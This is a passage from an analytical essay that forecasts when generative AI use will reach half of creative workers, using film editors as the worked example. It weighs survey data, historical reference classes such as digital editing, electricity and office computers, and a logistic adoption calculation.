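Programmers and mathematicians have adopted AI faster than creative workers. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions.

Anthropic's figure measures the share of work done, the strictest of the four thresholds, but its engineers are not a typical workforce. They build the tool and can use new versions before customers do, and many presumably joined because they believed in it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing what the model can do.

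Adoption is much lower among companies in general. In a US Census Bureau survey, 18% of American firms used AI in at least one part of the business between November 2025 and January 2026 (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). Even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share was 50% to 60%. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

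AI's share of output can also rise without people producing less. If an engineer writes 100 lines of code a day and a model adds 900, the model has written 90% of the code, although the engineer writes as much as before. Deezer's uploads have grown in a similar way.

The mathematics figure is a looser measure because it could include papers in which AI only tidied the prose as well as those in which it proved the main theorem. It resembles the share of films that used a digital camera for at least some shots. It also depends on authors disclosing their use of AI, so the true share of papers with AI help is probably higher.

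Among Americans in general, 62% used generative AI at work or in their personal lives in May 2026, according to *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab page that tracks several surveys. Nearly 90% of users did so weekly, but only a quarter, or about 15% of the population, did so daily. In Deezer's Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, published in November 2026, 84% had used AI at least a few times, 49% used it weekly and 25% used it daily.

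Creative workers' use of generative AI is not unusual compared with these figures. ONS cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that found 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026. The share among game workers was lower, at 36%, a few months earlier, although the questions and countries differed.

### Where each measure falls on the historical range

Generative AI is in its fifth year, so any adoption measure already above 50% is ahead of all five earlier successes, which took 6 to 15 years to reach that level. Measures still below 50% are best compared with earlier tools at the same age. Based on the fitted curves, digital editing was used in 1.5% to 6% of Hollywood features and digital cameras in 3% to 5% of releases three to four years after each tool's first practical product.

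| Measure | Group and date | Share | Past half? | Against earlier tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has tried AI | UK journalists, 2024 | 84% | Yes | Far ahead |
| Has tried AI | Music creators, early 2026 | About 70% | Yes | Far ahead |
| Company uses AI | UK design firms, 2026 | 53% | Yes | Far ahead |
| Company uses AI | UK film, TV and photography firms, 2026 | 44% | No | Ahead |
| Company uses AI | UK music and arts firms, 2026 | 22% | No | Ahead |
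| Uses AI weekly | UK journalists, 2024 | About a third, or 56% | Depends on wording | Ahead |
| Uses generative AI in own job | Game workers, late 2025 | 36% | No | Ahead |
| Uses AI regularly | Music creators, early 2026 | About 20% | No | Ahead |
| Generates first drafts monthly | UK journalists, 2024 | 10% | No | Slightly ahead |
| Generates game assets | Game workers, late 2025 | 7% | No | Slightly ahead |
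| Share of tracks uploaded | Deezer, October 2026 | About half | On peak days | Far ahead |
| Share of streams | Deezer, October 2026 | 1–3% | No | Slightly behind |

In most rows, the last column overstates generative AI adoption relative to earlier tools, because the old figures are shares of films and most of the recent ones count any use. The rows about generated drafts, game assets and streams are the most comparable to the old figures, and in those rows generative AI is roughly where earlier tools were at the same age.

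The forecast counts occasional use in paid work as adoption. By that standard, more than half of British journalists may already have adopted generative AI, though much of their use was transcription. More than half of music creators may have too, if enough of their experimenting was on paid jobs. Adoption among game workers and novelists had not passed half.

It is also unclear how fast these shares are still rising. *AI and the creative industries* (Davies, Siddique and colleagues, 2025), a London School of Economics report partly funded by Netflix, gives the same 36% for game developers in GDC's previous survey. However, GDC changed its method and advises against comparing the two years. Over the same period, the share of game professionals who thought generative AI was bad for the industry rose from 30% to 52% (GDC, 2026). Of the three surveys of American workers that the Stanford Digital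 Economy Lab follows, two show use at work still rising towards 50% and one shows it falling.

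## Testing whether generative AI belongs in the class

The five tools in the base rate suggest that generative AI use will reach half of a creative profession sometime between 2028 and 2037, if it ever does. This range is useful only if generative AI spreads for similar reasons and meets similar obstacles. People who reject the comparison usually argue that generative AI can do the work itself, costs little to try, improves within months, and was trained on people's work without their consent. These differences do not all shift the forecast in the same direction.

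### Software that can do the work

Avid's editing software still needed an editor to run it, but a publisher can use an image generator to make a book cover without hiring an illustrator. This makes generative AI look more like a substitute for creative workers than a tool for them.

But earlier tools also eliminated jobs. One synthesizer player replaced eight string players in *Grand Hotel*, and thousands of projectionists lost their jobs to digital projection. Generative AI therefore differs from earlier tools in degree, and how much it differs depends on how often it does a whole job.

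So far, generative AI seldom does most or all of a task in a worker's place. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, surveyed 1,106 employed Americans in July for *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). It found that 20% said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Among people who designed software, 10% had AI do most or all of that task, and the share was below 7% for each of the other nine tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of American firms using AI used it to support employees' tasks, while only 2% reported cutting jobs.

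Replacement can also distort the share of users, which is the measure being forecast. Suppose 40 of 100 illustrators use generative AI. If 20 of the other 60 lose their commissions and leave the trade, the share of users rises from 40% to 50% although nobody new has started using it. Replacement would then bring forward the date when most illustrators use it, while the profession shrank. A forecaster should not adjust the date for this effect, but should report the size of the occupation next to the share of users.

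### What cheap access removes

The first Avids cost $50,000 to $80,000, while a basic ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month. Anthropic (2025) estimates that AI reached in two years an adoption rate that took the internet about five. It attributes this speed to how useful AI already is, and to the fact that AI runs on existing digital infrastructure and people can use it by typing or speaking. Anthropic develops the Claude models, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation, but the explanation is plausible.

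Workers can also use generative AI without waiting for an employer to buy it. According to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), 36% of Americans who had used AI in the past week had used it to help with work. About 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot, and another 18% weren't sure.

However, missing complements delayed the adoption of digital editing and digital cameras more than high prices did. Even a free CMX 600 would have been useless for cutting a feature film in 1971. Today, a cheap AI subscription doesn't give a film editor generated shots that match the surrounding footage or a studio's permission to send unreleased scenes to an outside company, both of which the editor may need.

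Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish deployment, which is making a capability available, from diffusion, which happens as people change how they work. People who joined the internet in the 1990s had to wait for computers to become affordable, and they learned to use it gradually as connections improved. With AI, everyone can try a new capability at once, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this probably makes diffusion only slightly faster.

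One of their examples supports both sides. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use rose sharply. Availability had not been enough, but OpenAI could supply the missing complement, automatic model selection, in a product update, whereas editors in the 1980s had to wait for an entire industry to make better disks.

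Cheap access should therefore make occasional use start sooner. Three years passed between the Avid's launch and the first four Hollywood features cut digitally, so where no survey shows how many people use the tool, it is reasonable to subtract two or three years from the expected adoption time. Where a survey exists, its results already include the effect, so subtracting the years would count it twice. For generated material in finished films, where the missing complements matter more, subtracting at most a year seems defensible.

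### Models that improve within months

Rapid improvement should help adoption, because a professional who rejected a tool in spring may find it good enough by autumn. Software also reaches users quickly. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models moves to the newest one within two months.

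Improvement in the models can make people wait to adopt them. Suppose an editor needs 40 hours to learn a method of working with a model, and the method then saves five hours a month. The editor breaks even after eight months. If a new version makes the method obsolete after six months, the editor has saved only 30 hours and would have done better to wait. If the method still works and the new version saves ten hours a month, the editor breaks even after seven months. Improvement is therefore a reason to delay only when it makes much of what people have learned obsolete.

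There is some evidence that learning to use generative AI for some tasks carries over to others. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that experienced users applied it to more of their tasks, and that people whose jobs included tasks well suited to it were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. This fits the idea that people make the effort to learn the tool once and then find more uses for it. It could also mean that enthusiasts both start earlier and use it for more tasks.

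According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, senior executives surveyed in seven countries between May and July 2026 mostly expected generative AI adoption at their firms to fall over the next three years. The largest expected declines were in the US, the UK and Germany. The published summary gives no reason, so the expected decline could reflect disappointment, a switch to other kinds of AI, or a decision to wait.

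Film productions have another reason to be cautious, because a model might change between the shoot and the release a year later, and shots from the new version might not match the old ones. Since there are reasons on both sides and no measurement of their relative strength, a forecaster should widen the range by about a year at each end without moving the middle.

### Training data, consent and audience dislike

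AI developers trained generative models on existing works, often without asking the people who made them, so some professionals see using the models as helping to exploit their colleagues. Avid, by contrast, did not need editors' old films to build its software. Music sampling is the closest precedent, but a listener might recognise a sample and its owner could ask for payment, whereas a generated picture rarely shows which works it came from.

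Union contracts have so far let individuals use generative AI. For example, a Hollywood writer can ask a chatbot for help with a scene if the company agrees.

Many people also use AI despite disliking it. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that 52% of American workers told Gallup they used AI at work in the second quarter of 2026, despite widespread apprehension. Only 30% used it frequently and 15% daily.

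A stronger backlash is possible. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, warns that the public's instinctive reaction could make AI's path more like that of American nuclear power. The comparison has limits, because a nuclear plant needs a government licence and billions of dollars, while an illustrator needs only a laptop to use generative AI. It works better for large studios, whose lawyers could ban a tool after one bad court ruling.

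Audience dislike should mainly delay visible uses of AI, as it did with 3D and high-frame-rate film. A delay of about a year seems reasonable for employees whose clients can forbid AI, and no delay for freelancers who choose their own tools. The estimated chance that adoption never reaches half should account for a possible major legal defeat.

### Law, medicine and accounting

These precedents come mostly from successful films and hit records, though forecasters sometimes apply them to professions in general. Film and music have unusual features. Each film is a separate project, so a director can try a new camera on one and return to the old camera on the next. A few studios account for much of the spending, and nobody needs a licence to edit a film or produce a song.

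| Feature | Film and music | Law, medicine and accounting | Likely effect on adoption there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tools | New choice for each project | Shared record systems that last for years | Slower |
| Right to practise | No licence | Licence that a regulator can withdraw | Slower for decisions, little effect on notes and drafts |
| Cost of an error | Usually a weak scene or another take | Harm to a patient or client, and legal liability | Slower |
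| Private material | Unreleased work | Medical, legal and financial records | Slower where outside software would see it |
| Type of work | Mostly pictures and sound | Many documents and figures | Faster |

In medicine, the result depends heavily on the task. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but that includes transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. On a logistic curve rising at that rate, reaching a majority would take another 20 years. The one-point rise is too small to support a forecast, since sampling error could explain it and models have improved greatly since. Still, forecasting that most doctors will use AI is very different from forecasting that most will consult it about diagnoses.

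A profession may change slowly even when AI performs a task well. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points out that forecasters instead expect radiology to grow for decades. These forecasts are evidence about jobs and do not show that radiologists avoid AI.

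The slides make a similar distinction in law. Software can search, summarise and translate documents, but writing a legal argument takes judgment, and a lawyer's job is not answering bar exam questions. A lawyer who files a brief citing an invented case has to answer for it in court. Lawyers will therefore probably adopt AI quickly for searching documents and more slowly for writing arguments.

However, Bick and colleagues found the highest adoption in management and professional occupations, especially business, finance and computing. Clerical workers used generative AI less than researchers had predicted from their tasks, perhaps because of privacy or compliance rules, or limited technical skills. Some occupations with low predicted use had high adoption, and workers in them tended to have a lot of autonomy. An accountant who decides how to prepare a spreadsheet may therefore start using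 generative AI sooner than a clerk in the same firm who must follow a fixed procedure.

Depending on the scoring method, predictions based on tasks alone explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations. About four in five occupations had adoption above 20%, but only one in six had adoption above 70%. Most professions therefore contain many users and many non-users who do similar work, and the creative base rate can't be used to predict which professions will pass 50% adoption next.

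Regulation can greatly affect how quickly a working technology spreads. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, finds that genetically modified crops take an average of about 16.5 years to go from discovery to regulatory approval. After approval, modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the US but five in South Africa, partly because South Africa's approval process was simpler. An AI system that diagnoses patients may need similar approval, while a chatbot that tidies a doctor's letter probably will not.

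### Electricity or consumer apps

A forecaster could also compare generative AI with major technologies outside creative work from the last 150 years. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and conclude that it will take decades to transform the economy. Epoch AI compares it with household goods and apps, and concludes that people are adopting AI faster than almost any earlier technology.

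Electricity was slow to raise factory productivity because owners had to reorganize their factories around it. At first they replaced the steam engine with an electric dynamo and left the machines where they were, according to History News Network. Productivity barely improved. Eventually they redesigned factories on a single floor, arranged machines in the order of the work, and gave each worker a small motor. Workers then needed more training and different contracts. In the terms used for film editing, owners adopted electricity long before their factories absorbed it.

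Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays at each stage as researchers develop methods, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organisations adapt. In the slides, Narayanan contrasts the 40% of American adults who used generative AI with the 0.5–3.5% of work hours in which they used it. Kapoor and Narayanan also object to the chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, because it compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and with Netflix, which launched with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users.

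Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) test the argument on software, where adoption has been exceptionally rapid and there are few legal barriers. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* cites research on 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code, but only 30% more software releases. They explain that programmers still have to decide what to build, check it and take responsibility for it. Similarly, an editor who generated a first assembly in minutes would still have to work out with the director what a scene should do.

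The main evidence in Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (July 2025) is a graph of how many American households owned various technologies over time. Epoch estimated that the time to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years around 1900 to about 17 around 2000. If that trend continued, a technology introduced in 2022 would take about eight years to reach 10% of households and 12 to reach 50%. Epoch estimated that ChatGPT took just under two years to reach 10% of Americans as weekly users, and about six months more to reach 30%.

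The graph covers mostly consumer electronics, and a household that buys a microwave makes a different commitment from a person who opens a free website. Epoch also included only technologies that reached 70% of households by 2005, which introduces selection bias, though Epoch says this does not substantially change the result. Counting from GPT-3 in 2020 would add two years, but AI would still reach 10% in under four years, half the time the slow forecast predicted.

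By December 2025, Epoch described adoption as roughly on trend worldwide. But the share of American registered voters using AI at least once or twice a week rose only slightly, from 36.5% in June and July to 38.9% in November. Epoch's 2026 survey also found widespread but partial use at work. Both camps could accept these figures.

*Does technology spread faster than ever before?*, by WIPO economists Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), covers a broader set of 31 technologies in 139 countries. Steamships took 117 years to spread worldwide, railways 77, and 4G mobile networks two. In a related working paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink and colleagues put the average lag at 50 years for technologies before 1950 and 15 for those after 2000. These lags measure how long a technology takes to reach countries, and a country can have 4G long before most of its people do. Newer technologies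 do not always spread quickly, either. WIPO reports that clean energy technologies usually need decades to gain even 1% of their market.

Office computers are a better comparison for a forecast about work. The share of employed adults using a computer at work rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997, according to Census Bureau figures cited by Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the share of American workers using generative AI for their jobs at 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 and 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. That rise took less than two years, and would have taken about six at the average pace of office computers.

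The rival classes are mostly useful for different forecasts. Epoch's evidence concerns how many people use a technology, so the faster class should get more weight in forecasting the year when half of editors will use generative AI. The electricity argument concerns how long it takes to reorganise work around a technology, so electricity should get more weight in forecasting when studios will hire fewer assistants because of generative AI.

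Some people think both kinds of precedent will stop applying because very capable AI could help remove the obstacles to its own use, so that each step of automation speeds up the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes this argument and calls the current evidence mixed, because fast uptake with little effect on the whole economy fits both a slow transformation and the early years of a rapid one. Whether the precedents still apply matters less for forecasts of the next few years than for forecasts of 2040.

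### A procedure, with film editors as the example

To make these judgments open to checking, a forecaster can follow five steps:

1. Define the group, the kind of use and the threshold.
2. Write down what several reference classes predict before adjusting any of them.
3. Find out why the classes disagree.
4. Record each adjustment, with its reason and its size, and count each cause only once.
5. Name an observation that would reverse the main adjustments, and a date for checking it.

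In this example, the group is American film and television editors, adoption means using generative AI at least occasionally in paid work, and the threshold is half the group.

| Reference class | Years from first product to half | Date if counted from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Five creative tools, median | 13 | 2035 |
| Household technologies, on Epoch's trend | 12 | 2034 |
| Office computers, from the IBM PC of 1981 | 16 | 2038 |
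| American workers' use of generative AI, extrapolated | About 4 | Late 2026 or early 2027 |

The last row extends the survey of American workers along a logistic curve. It differs from the other rows mainly because generative AI skipped most of the slow early years that earlier tools went through, when few people could get them. Past technology changes in creative work are therefore a poor guide to how many editors use generative AI now, but surveys can supply that number. The past adoption curves still help to show how fast a share rises once it is well above 10%.

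No survey isolates film editors, so the closest available figure has to stand in for them. In late 2025, 30% of people at game studios used generative AI in their jobs. For the steepness k, digital cameras give about 0.41 a year, and American workers' use of generative AI rose at almost the same rate, 0.42, in the year to mid-2026. With a current share p, the time to reach half is:

years to half = ln((1 − p) / p) / k

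For 30%, this is 0.85 / 0.41, or about 2.1 years from November 2025, which gives the end of 2027. The adjustments are then:

| Claimed difference | Adjustment | Middle of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap access | None, since the survey already includes it | End of 2027 |
| AI can do the work itself | None, but report how many editors remain | End of 2027 |
| Clients can ban AI, and studios guard unreleased footage | One year later | End of 2028 |
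| Models keep improving | None, but widen the range by a year each way | End of 2028 |
| Legal disputes and backlash | None, but allow for them in the chance of never reaching half | End of 2028 |

The one-year delay also accounts for the programmers at game studios, who probably use AI more than editors do. If the true starting share was between 15% and 40%, the same calculation gives dates from late 2027 to early 2031. The extra year at each end widens the range to between the end of 2026 and early 2032.

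The unadjusted chance of never reaching half was 33%. For occasional use by editors, about a 15% chance of falling short by 2040 seems more reasonable, because audiences would rarely notice such use and nearly half of American workers already use generative AI. This is a judgment, and some executives expect their firms to use generative AI less, which is a reason not to go much lower.

The adjusted date is about six years earlier than the 2035 median for creative tools, and most of the change comes from assuming that editors resemble game workers. If only 5% of editors had been using generative AI in late 2025, the same calculation would give early 2034, close to the unadjusted forecast. Surveying a few hundred editors would improve the forecast more than adding another historical case.

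A stricter definition would also delay the date. Only about 7% of game workers generated assets such as images or sounds. If the estimate starts from 7% and keeps the one-year delay, half of editors would be putting generated material into their cuts by about spring 2033. That may still be too early, since few editors have the final say over what ends up in the finished picture.

A survey of editors at the end of 2027 could test the main forecast, which implies that about 40% will be using generative AI by then. If only 20% were using it, the forecast date would move to 2031. If more than half were, the one-year delay was a mistake. The survey would need to protect respondents' identities, because editors whose clients ban AI might otherwise deny using it.

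A monthly poll can check the assumed steepness of 0.41. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) began in October with 2,015 American adults and will repeat the same core questions each month, including some about use at work. The poll has too few editors to count them separately, but if use did not grow among workers in general for a year, that steepness would be hard to defend. Using the slower average since 2024, about 0.29 a year, would move the editors' date to late 2029.
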